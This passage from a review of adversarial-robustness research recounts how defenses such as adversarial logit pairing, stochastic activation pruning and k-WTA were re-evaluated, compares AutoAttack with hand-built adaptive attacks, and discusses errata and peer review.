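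Mosbach and colleagues' results on Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, allow a partial check of the second point. Among models trained on half clean and half attacked images without logit pairing, the one trained on untargeted attacks kept 17.9% accuracy under their strongest attack with random targets, and the one trained on targeted attacks kept 9.4%. When training used only attacked images, the order reversed, with 12.5% for the untargeted model and 16.3% for the targeted one. But that untargeted model had trained badly, with only 19.6% accuracy on clean images, so the reversal is weak evidence against the explanation.

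### Longer attacks and many restarts

Mosbach and colleagues tested all three methods, mostly on models they trained themselves, and varied how much of the training used attacked images. In the table, "pairing only" means the model learned its labels from clean images, and attacked copies entered training only through the ALP term. "Half adversarial" with ALP is closest to the method Kannan and colleagues described. Each cell gives robust accuracy in per cent under a baseline attack, then under the strongest attack.

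| Training | MNIST, 76.5/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | Tiny ImageNet, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 3.9 → 0.4 |
| CLP | 62.4 → 4.1 | 2.8 → 0.0 | 12.2 → 0.7 |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6 → 5.0 | 27.0 → 1.7 | 12.8 → 0.8 |
| ALP, pairing only | 96.0 → 88.9 | 23.6 → 10.7 | 12.2 → 0.3 |
| Half adversarial | 92.7 → 88.2 | 18.6 → 7.3 | 25.1 → 9.4 |
| Half adversarial + ALP | 97.2 → 89.9 | 21.8 → 10.5 | 26.3 → 13.5 |
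| Fully adversarial | 95.2 → 88.0 | 16.0 → 6.7 | 25.5 → 16.3 |
| Fully adversarial + ALP | 96.6 → 85.7 | 19.0 → 6.4 | 25.4 → 16.5 |

The attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 were untargeted, while those on Tiny ImageNet used random targets. The adversarial-training and ALP models in the Tiny ImageNet column had been trained on attacks targeting the class with the lowest predicted probability.

CLP and logit squeezing, the variants that take less computation, fell to 5% accuracy or less on every dataset. These weren't the original models, and the squeezed MNIST model started lower than the published one (70.6% against 86.4%), but such a large drop on all three datasets leaves little reason to think the originals were different. Mosbach and colleagues concluded that the two methods only make it harder for a gradient-based attack to find adversarial examples. Their plots of the loss for a CLP model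 on MNIST show many local maxima, where every small step lowers the loss and the attack stops.

That is why restarts made such a difference. If a single random start has a one in a thousand chance of reaching an adversarial example for some image, an attack with one start will nearly always miss it, and the image will be counted as robust. The chance that 10,000 independent starts all miss is 0.999 to the power 10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. For the CLP model, Mosbach and colleagues plotted the loss reached from each of 10,000 starts and marked the value −ln(0.1), about 2.3. Above that value, the model gives the correct digit a probability below 10%, so one of the other nine digits must be more likely and the attack has succeeded.

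The loss plots are a less reliable sign of gradient masking than these examples suggest. The pairing-only ALP model on MNIST also has a local maximum at the original image, which looks like a textbook case of gradient masking, yet it kept 88.9% accuracy under the strongest attack with all its restarts. A bumpy loss surface is a good reason to run a stronger attack, but it isn't a substitute for running one. The same caution applies to the plots by Engstrom and colleagues, though the 0.6% accuracy they measured had already shown that the model they tested was not robust.

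### How the attack settings reversed a ranking

Mosbach and colleagues also tested a Tiny ImageNet model that Kannan and colleagues had released, and its measured robustness depended heavily on the attack. Against ten steps of size 2/255 with one random start, its accuracy was 31.8%, the highest of the thirteen models tested on that dataset. Against 400 steps of size 4/255, its accuracy was 10.0%. Adding 100 restarts to the 400-step attack reduced it to 3.6%, lower than that of any of the seven models whose classification loss included attacked images.

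Scores for adversarially trained models fell much less. The model trained on half clean images and half images altered by untargeted attacks went from 23.1% to 21.5% and then 17.9%. A weak attack therefore overstates robustness more for models in which adversarial examples are hard to find, so comparing defenses at equal attack settings can still favour the wrong one.

The attacker's choice of target class had a smaller effect, but it could change whether ALP appeared to help. For models trained only on attacked images, adding ALP raised robust accuracy by 0.2 points when the attacker aimed at a random class and lowered it by 2.1 points when the attacker aimed at the least likely one. For models trained half on untargeted attacks, ALP raised robust accuracy by 2.2 points with random targets and 6.7 points with least-likely targets. These Tiny ImageNet figures all come from targeted attacks,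 so accuracy could be lower against an attacker who accepts any wrong label.

### How far the verdicts conflict

| | Engstrom and colleagues | Mosbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Methods tested | ALP | ALP, CLP, logit squeezing |
| Models | One released ResNet-v2-50 | Their own, plus one released Tiny ImageNet model |
| Data | ImageNet at 64 × 64 | MNIST, CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet |
| Bound (L∞) | 16/255 | 76.5/255 on MNIST, 16/255 elsewhere |
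| Attack goal | Targeted, as in the original claim | Untargeted on MNIST and CIFAR-10; random or least-likely target on Tiny ImageNet |
| Accuracy of the released model | 0.6% | 3.6% (random target), 4.2% (least-likely target) |
| Verdict on ALP | Not robust | May give some robustness, far less than claimed |

The two evaluations do not conflict on the released models. Each group tested a different model at the same perturbation bound and reduced its accuracy under attack to near zero. Both results are also evidence against the idea that ALP had achieved robustness of around 28% on ImageNet-like data.

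The two evaluations disagree about the method in general, and on that question Mosbach and colleagues had more evidence, because they could compare models with and without the pairing term. Under the strongest attack, adding ALP to half-adversarial training raised robust accuracy by 1.7 points on MNIST, 3.2 on CIFAR-10 and 4.1 on Tiny ImageNet. Adding it to fully adversarial training changed the results by −2.3, −0.3 and +0.2 points. One plausible reading is that the pairing term mainly gives attacked images more weight, which helps when half of the training images are clean and does little when none are. ALP can also reduce clean accuracy by more than it raises robust accuracy. In the Tiny ImageNet models trained half on untargeted attacks, it raised robust accuracy against random targets by 2.2 points and lowered clean accuracy by 17.3 points.

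The most favourable result for ALP is pairing-only training on MNIST, which raised accuracy under attack from zero to 88.9%, slightly above adversarial training. The same recipe kept 10.7% on CIFAR-10 and 0.3% on Tiny ImageNet. The released Tiny ImageNet model was also trained this way, with no attacked images in its classification loss, although the published method includes them. A near-zero result for that model is therefore weaker evidence about the published method than it first appears. The fairer test is half-adversarial training with ALP, which kept 13.5% on Tiny ImageNet, well above zero but about half the accuracy measured under the baseline attack.

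Mosbach and colleagues became a little more cautious. In their October 2018 abstract, they wrote that ALP "can give indeed robustness". In the March 2019 version, they wrote that it "may indeed provide" it, and warned that results under PGD depend heavily on the attack's parameters. The softer wording fits the evidence better, since even 10,000 restarts give only an upper limit on robust accuracy.

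### The published record and later work

The ImageNet figures in the original paper are for InceptionV3 and ResNet-101, and neither evaluation tested those networks. The indirect evidence against the 27.9% figure is still strong. The original test used at most ten steps, and a ten-step attack made the released Tiny ImageNet model look far more robust than it was. The 27.9% figure would hold only if InceptionV3 were an exception, which a longer attack on it could test.

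The abstract of *Adversarial Logit Pairing* still gives the improvement from 1.5% to 27.9% and mentions neither evaluation. The official implementation was hosted in a public collection of research code, whose maintainers later archived it along with other projects they no longer maintained. This was routine and doesn't amount to a retraction.

Later researchers treated ALP as a variant of adversarial training that might be worth improving. *Adaptive Adversarial Logits Pairing* (2020) argues that the pairing term is weighted too heavily for a noticeable part of the training images and interferes with learning the correct label. That would fit the drop in clean accuracy on Tiny ImageNet. Mosbach and colleagues had found almost no robustness in CLP and logit squeezing, the variants that take less computation. A year later, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* still described the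 "unexpected success" of CLP and presented logit squeezing as another way to increase robustness.

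## Stochastic activation pruning: a mistaken break and a joint erratum

In 2018, Athalye and colleagues re-tested nine defenses and reported breaking six completely and a seventh in part. Their study won a best paper award at ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences. One of the six complete breaks was invalid because the evaluators had re-implemented the defense, stochastic activation pruning (SAP), incorrectly and attacked a weaker version. In 2020, SAP's first author and one of the evaluators published a joint erratum with a new attack that also broke the defense as originally published.

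### Nine defenses from one conference

ICLR, another main conference, accepted thirteen papers on defenses in 2018. Athalye and colleagues selected the nine that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Because they included every such paper, they couldn't pick only the easy targets, and their results are some evidence of how well researchers were testing defenses at the time.

Seven of the nine relied on what the study calls obfuscated gradients, a kind of gradient masking that comes in three forms. Shattered gradients arise when a defense contains a step with no usable gradient, such as JPEG compression. Stochastic gradients come from randomness in the defense. Vanishing or exploding gradients occur when a defense runs a long chain of computation on every image, so the gradient becomes extremely small or extremely large on its way back to the pixels. The evaluators mostly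 used BPDA against the first and third forms and EoT against the second.

Some of the original tests were weak because the defenders thought a stronger one was infeasible. One defense resized and padded each image at random before classifying it. Its defenders had attacked a small fixed set of resizing patterns and dismissed an attack over many more as computationally impossible. EoT only needs to sample from the patterns, and it reduced the defense's accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

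A second group reached similar conclusions at almost the same time. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, tested five defenses and were finalizing their paper when the other study appeared. They define a model's obscurity to an attack as the gap between its true risk under the worst allowed perturbation and the risk that the attack measures. Their main tool for exposing that gap was SPSA, a search method that doesn't need the defense's gradients at all. It picks a random vector v, with +1 or −1 for every pixel value, and compares the model's output on either side of the image:

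g = v · [ f(x + δv) − f(x − δv) ] / 2δ

Here f measures how far the correct label's score exceeds the highest score of any wrong label, and δ is a small step. Averaging g over many random vectors estimates the gradient, which the attack follows to reduce f. The method is slow, but it still works despite rounding steps and vanishing gradients.

Both groups attacked four of the same defenses, counting JPEG compression, which was one of several image transformations proposed in a single paper. The table gives the accuracy left after each group's attack.

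| Defense | Form of obfuscation | Athalye and colleagues | Uesato and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | Below adversarial training alone | – |
| Image transformations | Shattered | 0% | 0% (JPEG only) |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Shattered | 2% | – |
| SAP | Stochastic | 0% | – |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | 0% | 1% |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing | 9% | 10% |
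| Defense-GAN | Vanishing | 55% | – |
| Adversarial training | None found | About 50% | 47% |

The PixelDefend results are directly comparable, although the perturbation bounds are not the same for every defense. PixelDefend uses a model of natural images to clean up each picture before classification. Both groups attacked it on CIFAR-10 with changes of about 8/255, using separate implementations and unrelated attacks, and their results differ by one point. If one test had a programming mistake, the results would be unlikely to agree this closely. On random resizing, Uesato and colleagues' 1% is in one respect the stronger result, because they allowed changes of only 2/255, a quarter of the other group's bound.

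Adversarial training withstood both groups' attacks. Only 0.2% of the images had an adversarial example that SPSA found and PGD had missed. This is evidence that the two groups' attacks do not break every defense, strong or weak. Uesato and colleagues did not test SAP, however, so for more than two years the verdict on it rested on a single re-implementation.

### How SAP prunes a network

*Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense* (Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) proposes defending a trained network by switching off a random selection of its neurons each time it processes an image. The method, SAP, requires no further training. It draws on game theory, where a player may do better by choosing moves at random when an opponent can predict any fixed move.

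Neurons with large outputs are more likely to stay on. Suppose a layer has m neurons with outputs h₁ to hₘ. SAP gives neuron j a sampling probability proportional to the size of its output:

pⱼ = |hⱼ| / (|h₁| + … + |hₘ|)

It then draws r times from these probabilities, with replacement, and keeps every neuron that it has drawn at least once. The chance that a neuron with probability p is missed on one draw is 1 − p, and on all r draws (1 − p)^r, so the probability of keeping it is

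q = 1 − (1 − p)^r

SAP sets the other neurons to zero and divides the output of each remaining neuron by its q. An output h therefore becomes h/q with probability q and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is still h.

If all outputs in a large layer are equal, then p = 1/m. With r = m draws, q is about 1 − 1/e, or 63%, so SAP switches off more than a third of the neurons. Doubling the draws to r = 2m raises q to about 1 − 1/e², or 86%, and SAP then switches off about one neuron in seven. When outputs differ, SAP switches off neurons with small outputs more often. At r = m, it keeps a neuron with four times the average output 98% of the time, and one with a quarter of the average 22% of the time.

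The number of draws therefore controls how random the defense is. Pruning adds a variance of h²(1 − q)/q to a neuron's output. In the equal-output example this is 0.58h² at r = m and 0.16h² at r = 2m, so doubling the draws removes almost three quarters of the variance. Dhillon and colleagues explain that with many draws the pruned network behaves almost exactly like the original and the randomness stops being an advantage, while with few draws clean accuracy suffers. In their tests, r = m gave the best balance.

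### An early sign of gradient masking

On CIFAR-10, SAP with r = m lowered clean accuracy by 6.5 points and raised accuracy under a single-step attack by 12 to 16 points for changes of up to 4/255. Dhillon and colleagues also ran an iterative attack, and those results deserved more attention than they got. At each step, the attack averaged ten gradients and moved each pixel by 1/255. They attacked SAP directly and also tested it on images made by attacking the undefended network. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

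| Network and attack | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, attacked directly | 89.8 | 66.3 | 50.1 | 31.0 |
| SAP, attacked directly | 83.3 | 82.0 | 80.2 | 76.7 |
| SAP, images made on the undefended network | 83.3 | 75.2 | 67.0 | 50.8 |

An attacker who knows everything about SAP should do at least as well as one who ignores it, because the informed attacker can always use the other's images. But the direct attack on SAP left 76.7% accuracy, while images from an attack that ignored SAP left 50.8%. The direct attack was clearly missing many adversarial examples, and 50.8% was the tightest upper bound on SAP's robustness at 4/255 in the SAP paper.

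Dhillon and colleagues noticed the gap and attributed it to the computation and noise involved in attacking a random network. Computing one gradient for 512 images took about 20 seconds on eight GPUs, so averaging a thousand gradients would have taken about six hours. This reasonably explains why the attack was weak, but Athalye and colleagues argue that a threat model should not limit an attacker's computing power, because a defense that only makes adversarial examples take longer to find is not more robust.

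### The missing average

The 2018 attack on SAP used EoT, averaging the gradients from ten random prunings at each step. Athalye and colleagues also took care to stop the gradients from exploding when the program divided by a q close to zero. They reported 9% accuracy at a bound of 0.015, just under 4/255, and 0% at 0.031. The 9% looked conclusive against the 76.7% that the SAP paper had reported at nearly the same bound.

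But SAP classifies an image by running it through the network several times, with a new random pruning each time, and averaging the outputs. The evaluators' copy left this step out. The step is easy to miss because the pseudocode in the SAP paper ends after one pass, and the averaging appears in a single sentence of the experiments section, right after an explanation of how the paper scores video games.

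Without averaging, each prediction depended on one noisy pass, and clean accuracy dropped. The evaluators compensated by doubling the number of draws from m to 2m. Dhillon and Carlini explain in the erratum that this kept clean accuracy at about 83%, which matched the published 83.3%, so the evaluators' copy of the defense looked correct on the most obvious check.

The doubling weakened the defense. Averaging the outputs makes SAP's answers steadier but leaves each pass as noisy as before, which is why the real version can prune so heavily. The copy got steadier answers by pruning less, which brought it closer to the undefended network and made its gradients easier to follow. In the one-neuron example, an attacker facing the real version would need nearly four times as many random draws as one facing the copy to average the noise down to the same level, and a deep network repeats the pruning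 in layer after layer.

### The repaired attack

When Dhillon and Carlini ran the 2018 attack on a correct version of SAP, it moved fewer than half of the images into the chosen wrong class. Transferred examples, which an attacker makes on one model and then tries on another, succeeded 70% of the time. This alone limits SAP's accuracy to 30%. The original paper had the same warning sign, since its transferred examples also outperformed an attack on the defense itself.

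Dhillon and Carlini settled the matter with a new attack that used BPDA, the substitute-gradient method, and reduced SAP's accuracy to 0.1%. BPDA's success makes sense because pruning leaves each neuron's average output unchanged. A network without pruning therefore closely approximates the defended one, and its gradient contains neither the random zeros nor the division by small values of q. The 2018 study had used BPDA on defenses with non-differentiable steps and EoT on randomized defenses. SAP's pruning is random, but BPDA worked much better against it than EoT did.

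SAP was therefore judged broken both before and after the erratum, but on entirely different evidence. Between 2018 and 2020, the claim that SAP was broken was true, but the published attack did not support it. The SAP paper's own results were better evidence, because the transferred images showed that the direct attack was weak. The study's count of complete breaks also stayed at six, but it would have fallen to five if the new attack had failed.

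### Checking a copy of a defense

Evaluators often have to rebuild a defense themselves. Athalye and colleagues counted only four of the nine defenses as having complete source code, and SAP was not one of them. The published SAP paper links to sample code, but that code was not written for checking other people's versions, and a reader who trusted the pseudocode had little reason to look for a missing step.

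In the slides for their ICML talk, Athalye and colleagues asked whether they had got it right. They said they had reproduced the original claims against the original weak attacks and shown their results to the defenses' authors. They added that they might still be wrong, but their code was public. For SAP, neither reproducing the claims nor sharing the results caught the error.

Reproducing the original clean accuracy is a weaker check than it sounds, because several settings affect it. An evaluator who adjusts one setting until the accuracy matches may be hiding a mistake in another. A mismatch before any adjustment is more informative. If a faithful copy with r = m should reach 83% and the evaluator's copy falls short, the most likely explanation is that something is missing, and it is best to find out what before changing r. Comparing the copy with the original at several values of r would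 be a stricter test, since an error that cancels out at one value will usually show up at others.

A better check is to save the attacked images and run them through the defenders' own implementation. The evaluators of *Ensemble everything everywhere* adopted a similar routine after their perturbation bug in 2024, and it also exposes a faulty copy of a defense. If the images fool only the copy, either the attack or the copy is poor, and the evaluators know to look for differences between the two implementations.

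The third safeguard eventually worked. The evaluators had released their re-implementation of every defense along with the attacks, so anyone could have found the missing average, but more than two years passed before someone reported it. Fort found the 2024 bug within weeks, even though he had to read a private repository to do it. Public code makes an error possible to find, but someone with a strong interest in the result still has to read it. After a paper has announced that a defense is broken, few people other than the defense's authors have much reason to do so.

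### One erratum, signed by both sides

Disputes over a defense usually leave two sets of papers, one from each side, and readers have to work out which results are still valid. Here, Dhillon, the first author of the SAP paper, and Carlini, one of the three evaluators, wrote a joint erratum that gives a single account both accept. The published break was invalid, but the defense did not work either. Carlini states in a footnote that the error was his alone.

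Joint authorship also makes the 0.1% figure more convincing than it would have been from the evaluators alone. The most likely objection to a second break would have been that the evaluators had misunderstood SAP again, and SAP's first author was well placed to rule that out.

The correction has not reached everyone who relies on the 2018 study. The abstract on the study's proceedings page still gives six complete breaks, which happens to be right, but does not mention the erratum. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) credits the study with showing that EoT is enough to expose defenses based on random noise, and cites neither the erratum nor the SAP paper. SAP is a counterexample to that claim, because the 2018 EoT attack was not enough and breaking the correct version took BPDA. One paper is not enough to tell how common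 the omission is.

The omission does little harm to Popovic and colleagues' own result, which concerns a different defense, parametric noise injection. This defense adds random noise to a network's weights or outputs and learns how much to add. In its original evaluation, it showed none of the five warning signs of gradient masking from the 2018 study. On a hundred ImageNet classes with changes of up to 4/255, one version raised accuracy under ordinary PGD from 50.9% to 60.6%. When the attack averaged 25 gradients per step, accuracy fell to 44.5%, below that of the same network without the noise. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding EoT to the list of checks and warn that some cases may go undetected even then, as SAP already had.

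## The large re-evaluations of 2020 and the question of automation

Two unusually large re-evaluations appeared in early 2020. In February, Tramèr and colleagues published attacks on thirteen defenses, each attack written for one defense. In March, Croce and Hein published AutoAttack and ran its four fixed attacks on more than fifty models from 35 papers. Almost every defense in either study proved weaker than its own paper had claimed. But the two groups disagreed about method. Croce and Hein wanted a test that anyone could run without adjusting it, while Tramèr and colleagues maintained that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". Four defenses appear in both studies, which allows a direct comparison.

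### Which defenses each group chose

Tramèr and colleagues chose defenses accepted at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS that clearly illustrated some idea. If two defenses shared an idea, or seemed likely to fail in the same way, they took only one. They reported results for every defense on their initial list, so they didn't reach thirteen out of thirteen by leaving out defenses they failed to break. The result still isn't a failure rate for the whole field, because the list mostly avoids variants of adversarial training, the approach with the best record.

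Croce and Hein covered a wider range of defenses, including many such variants. They used the original models when these were public or the defenders provided them, and retrained a few from released code. Several defenders did not reply or could not supply a model, so the study leaves out some of the defenses that were hardest to check.

### The four attacks in AutoAttack

Ordinary PGD uses a fixed step size, and the best size varies from model to model. Croce and Hein's replacement, Auto-PGD, adjusts the step size during the run. It begins with steps of 2ε, the full width of the allowed range. At each of a series of checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the moves since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. After halving, it restarts from the best point found. In a run of 100 iterations, the checkpoints fall at 22, 41, 57, 70,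 80, 87, 93 and 99, so a long, coarse exploration comes before a finer search.

Two of the four attacks are Auto-PGD with different losses. One uses cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which has a known weakness. Suppose a model gives three classes the scores 10, 8 and 5, with the correct class first. Multiplying every score by 100 changes none of the model's answers, but the probability of the correct class is now so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to exactly 1, and the gradient becomes zero. The other attack uses a loss that Croce and Hein designed to avoid this, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

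DLR = −(score of correct class − highest wrong score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

In the example, the loss is −(10 − 8)/(10 − 5) = −0.4 both before and after the multiplication. AutoAttack uses a targeted form of this loss, targeting each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes in turn.

The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the label. It treats the boundary between two classes as locally flat and moves towards it, again for nine target classes. The attack succeeds if the change it finds is within ε. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It makes random changes, checks the model's scores and keeps the changes that bring the image closer to being misclassified, using up to 5,000 queries per image.

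The mixture matters because each attack fails badly on some models. One CIFAR-10 model with 81.30% clean accuracy kept 79.67% under the cross-entropy attack but only 41.16% under the DLR attack. Square Attack was the most effective on each of nine models for handwritten digits, though it tied on one.

AutoAttack lowered the published robust accuracy of 48 of the 49 deterministic models, 13 of them by more than 10 points and 8 by more than 30. For the remaining model, it found a robust accuracy of 52.84%, compared with the published 52.81%, but the published evaluation had used 180 restarts of a 200-step attack, which takes far more computation. AutoAttack also lowered all nine published figures for randomized models. Croce and Hein recommended it as a minimum test for new defenses, not as the strongest possible attack.

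### Thirteen attacks written by hand

Tramèr and colleagues worked more slowly. For each defense they read the paper and the code, guessed why the original attack might have failed, tested the guess and revised the attack. They also published their unsuccessful attempts, because earlier studies had usually shown only the final attack without explaining how the researchers had found it.

Most of the defenders had already tried their own adaptive attacks. In the blog post *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, Carlini (2020) found that only three of the thirteen papers did not include one. The table gives five of the results, all on CIFAR-10.

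| Defense | Claimed | After the new attack | Main change to the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Odds are Odd: rejects images whose scores shift too much under random noise | Detects 71.4% of attacks | Detects none | Imitates the scores of a normal image from another class |
| Error-correcting codes: many networks, each making a two-way decision | 57% accuracy | Below 5% | Removes operations that made the gradients numerically unstable |
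| Mixup Inference: blends the input with other images and averages the outputs | About 57% | 43.9% | Computes gradients through the blending |
| EMPIR: three networks of different numerical precision vote | 13.5% at ε = 0.1 | 1.5% at ε = 0.031 | Attacks the average of the three networks' probabilities |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training: a detector for each class | 30% | 11% | Aims the classifier and the detector at the same wrong class |

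The last defense was tested with an attack whose loss looked sensible but could target the wrong detector. In this defense, a standard classifier first picks a class, and the detector for that class then accepts or rejects the image. The defenders' attack fooled the classifier and then raised the highest score among all the wrong-class detectors. It could therefore make the classifier label a cat as a dog, then use the rest of its allowed change to raise the truck detector's score, which has no effect once the classifier has picked "dog". The new attack picks one target class, changes the image until the classifier outputs that class, then raises the score of that class's detector. It repeats this for every other wrong class.

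Tramèr and colleagues had expected this defense to survive. A second version, which classifies with the detectors alone, fell from 55% to 37%. They argue that 37% is probably close to the true value, because the defense is simple and doubling the attack's steps to 200 and adding ten restarts lowered the figure by only about one more point. They acknowledge that this is a judgement, since no attack can prove it.

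### One attack from start to finish

*k*-winners-take-all (k-WTA) masks gradients deliberately, while most defenses that mask gradients do so by accident. In an ordinary network, how much a neuron passes on depends only on that neuron's own value. In k-WTA, the k largest values in a layer pass through unchanged and the rest become zero. The version that Tramèr and colleagues attacked keeps the top tenth of each layer.

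If a layer has the values 3.0, 2.1, 2.0 and 0.5, and k is 2, the output is 3.0, 2.1, 0, 0. If a tiny change in the image turns the middle values into 2.04 and 2.06, the output becomes 3.0, 0, 2.06, 0. The middle values each changed by 0.06, but their outputs jumped by about 2. The gradient only reflects changes that keep the same winners, so it contains no information about these jumps.

The defenders had tested k-WTA with gradient attacks of 20 to 40 steps, without repeats, and with adversarial examples transferred from a separately trained copy of the network. They considered transfer the strongest attack available to someone without gradients. Tramèr and colleagues disagreed, because two copies trained from different starting points can differ greatly internally, so examples made on one often fail on the other. The defenders had not tried attacks that query the defended model directly.

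The first attempt was a longer PGD run of 400 steps. The loss swung up and down instead of rising, and adversarial examples seemed to turn up by chance. The evaluators then plotted the gap between the correct class's score and the next highest score as they moved an image by at most 0.1% in a random direction. The gap stayed roughly level between repeated jumps.

Suppose the loss rises like a staircase, with each stair 0.1 units deep and 1 unit high. An attacker who measures the slope on a single stair gets zero. But a point one unit ahead is 20 units higher than a point one unit behind, and dividing by the distance of 2 gives the overall slope, 10. The attacker therefore needs to measure the loss over a wider region.

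At each of its 100 steps, the final attack estimates the average slope around the current image from 20,000 random perturbations. These are drawn in opposite pairs, with a standard deviation equal to the bound of 8/255. The evaluators describe the method as estimating gradients from finite differences, which would make it a close relative of SPSA, the gradient-free method that Uesato and colleagues used in 2018. But the formula in the paper averages the network's own gradients at the perturbed points, and on a perfect staircase those would all be zero. The released code settles which method the evaluators ran, so it is a better starting point than the paper for anyone repeating the attack.

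Accuracy fell from a claimed 13.1% to 0% for the plain model and from 50.0% to 0.16% for the version with adversarial training. Adversarial training alone gives the same type of network more than 40% accuracy, so adding k-WTA removed nearly all the robustness that training would have provided. This is probably because adversarial training depends on the strength of the attack it trains on, and k-WTA had severely weakened that attack.

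### Four defenses in both studies

The table compares robust accuracies for the defenses that both groups attacked, all on CIFAR-10. Bounds are 8/255 or the nearly identical 0.031 except where stated.

| Defense | AutoAttack | Hand-built attack |
|---|---|---|
| k-WTA | 18.50% | 0.16% |
| ME-Net, plain | 18.2% | 15% |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | 26.3% | 32% |
| New training loss (*Rethinking Softmax Cross Entropy*), plain | 0.00% | Below 0.5% |
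| Ensemble diversity, plain | 0.00% at ε = 0.02 | 0% at ε = 0.01 |

k-WTA looks like a clear win for the hand-built attack, but the numbers come from different networks. AutoAttack faced a DenseNet-121 with a claimed accuracy of 52.4%, and the hand-built attack faced a ResNet-18. The effort differed even more. Three of AutoAttack's components depend on gradients. The two versions of Auto-PGD cut accuracy from 79.28% to 39.99% and 32.34%, while FAB did not fool the model on a single extra image. Square Attack, with its 5,000 queries, was the strongest of the four and left 20.44%. When Croce and Hein allowed it 10,000 queries and ten restarts, it left 8.0% on a sample of 500 images. The hand-built attack used 20,000 perturbations at each of 100 steps, or two million per image. So some of the gap between 18.50% and 0.16% probably reflects computing power and not ingenuity, although someone still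 had to notice that this defense called for it.

ME-Net deletes random pixels, reconstructs the image and classifies the result. The original test had not averaged over this randomness. Tramèr and colleagues did so with expectation over transformation (EoT), averaging 40 gradients per attack step, which cut the accuracy of the model without adversarial training from 35% to 15%. For the adversarially trained model, AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy, 26.3%, than their adaptive attack did. The two groups may have tested different checkpoints, but if they tested the same one, 26.3% is the tighter upper bound on its robust accuracy and the adaptive attack was weaker than AutoAttack.

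On the other two defenses, both approaches found essentially no robustness. The defense with a new training loss is also the best example of why AutoAttack combines several attacks. Its clean accuracy was 93.52%, which Auto-PGD reduced to 89.48% with the cross-entropy loss and to 0.00% with the DLR loss. An evaluator who ran only the cross-entropy version would have ranked the model among the most robust ever built.

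Ensemble diversity trains several networks to disagree about the wrong classes. The hand-built attack on this defense mostly used better settings for PGD. Tripling the step size reduced the claimed accuracy of 48.4% to 26%. Using 50 iterations reduced it further to 20%, 250 iterations to 10%, and three repeats to 7%. A different attack, which starts from a badly distorted image and works back towards the original, reduced it to 0%.

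Hand-built attacks had a large advantage on at most one of these four defenses. But all four are defenses that AutoAttack can run on, and six of the thirteen are outside its scope as proposed. Five of those six reject suspicious inputs, so an attack has to fool a detector as well as a classifier, and one of the five works on speech. The sixth assumes the attacker can change only a limited number of pixels, whereas AutoAttack's published tests limit the size of the change. For defenses like these, someone has to define a successful attack before a program can search for one.

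### Contact with the defenders

Before submitting their paper, Tramèr and colleagues contacted the groups behind all thirteen defenses and offered to share code or adversarial examples so that each group could check the results. Twelve groups acknowledged that the attacks worked, and one never replied.

The correspondence also improved the tests. For Mixup Inference, the defenders advised which of their two variants to attack, and for ME-Net, they supplied trained models. *Turning a Weakness into a Strength* detects attacks partly by counting how many PGD steps it takes to change an image's label, and its code omitted PGD's usual sign operation. This looked like a mistake, but the defenders confirmed that it was intentional, so an evaluator who corrected it would have been testing a different defense.

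A defender's acknowledgement of a result is weaker evidence than an independent check. In 2018, the evaluators of stochastic activation pruning had also shown their results to the defenders, yet an error in their copy of the defense went unnoticed for two years. This kind of error was less likely in the 2020 study because all thirteen groups had released their code or provided it on request. Hosseini and others also provided outside confirmation for one defense, The Odds are Odd, by independently publishing a very similar attack on it in 2019.

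### What the NeurIPS reviewers thought

Tramèr and colleagues submitted the study to NeurIPS, which publishes its reviews. The three reviewers disagreed about whether breaking defenses counts as research. One saw the main contribution as guidance on how to evaluate a defense. Another, who wrote as a security expert, thought the paper was important because it exposed the low quality of the defense papers that conferences accept, but wanted a more exact account of what each attacker could access. The third doubted that the contribution was significant, because earlier papers had already shown that defenses fail under stronger attacks and the new attacks used known techniques.

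Tramèr and colleagues saw their use of known techniques as a strength because it showed that defenders already had the tools for a proper evaluation but had not used them well. New techniques would have given the false impression that these tools were missing.

Two of the reviewers also asked about AutoAttack. One wondered why the failures couldn't be reduced to a few automated strategies. The other noted that many of the thirteen defenses had fallen to better-tuned PGD and asked how many needed a careful adaptive attack. The overlap with Croce and Hein's study suggests that well under thirteen did. According to the meta-review of Tramèr and colleagues' paper, the reviewers agreed after several rounds of discussion that it had value "although being not perfect", and NeurIPS accepted it.

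Carlini explains in a blog post why conferences kept accepting defenses that didn't work. Each major conference was receiving between fifty and a hundred defense papers, too many for the few reviewers who knew how to test one. Defenders also had little to gain from seriously trying to break their own defenses, because someone who spends six months on a defense and then breaks it has a negative result that is hard to publish.

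### Searching for adaptive attacks

The phrase "cannot be automated" can mean that no fixed set of attacks is enough for every defense. The evidence supports this reading, since AutoAttack overstated the robustness of k-WTA in 2020 and of *Ensemble everything everywhere* in 2024. The phrase can also mean that no program can work out the right attack for a new defense, which is a much stronger claim.

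Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021) were the first to challenge the stronger claim, within a year, in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*. They observed that adaptive attacks consist largely of reusable parts, defined a space of possible combinations, and had a program search it for each defense. They tested 24 defended models. On ten, the search found 3.0% to 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, and on the rest it did about as well or slightly better. People had still chosen the parts, so the search would have failed against a defense that needed a new one. But Tramèr and colleagues had themselves reported that their thirteen attacks needed no new tools.

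### GPT-4 and AI-Guardian

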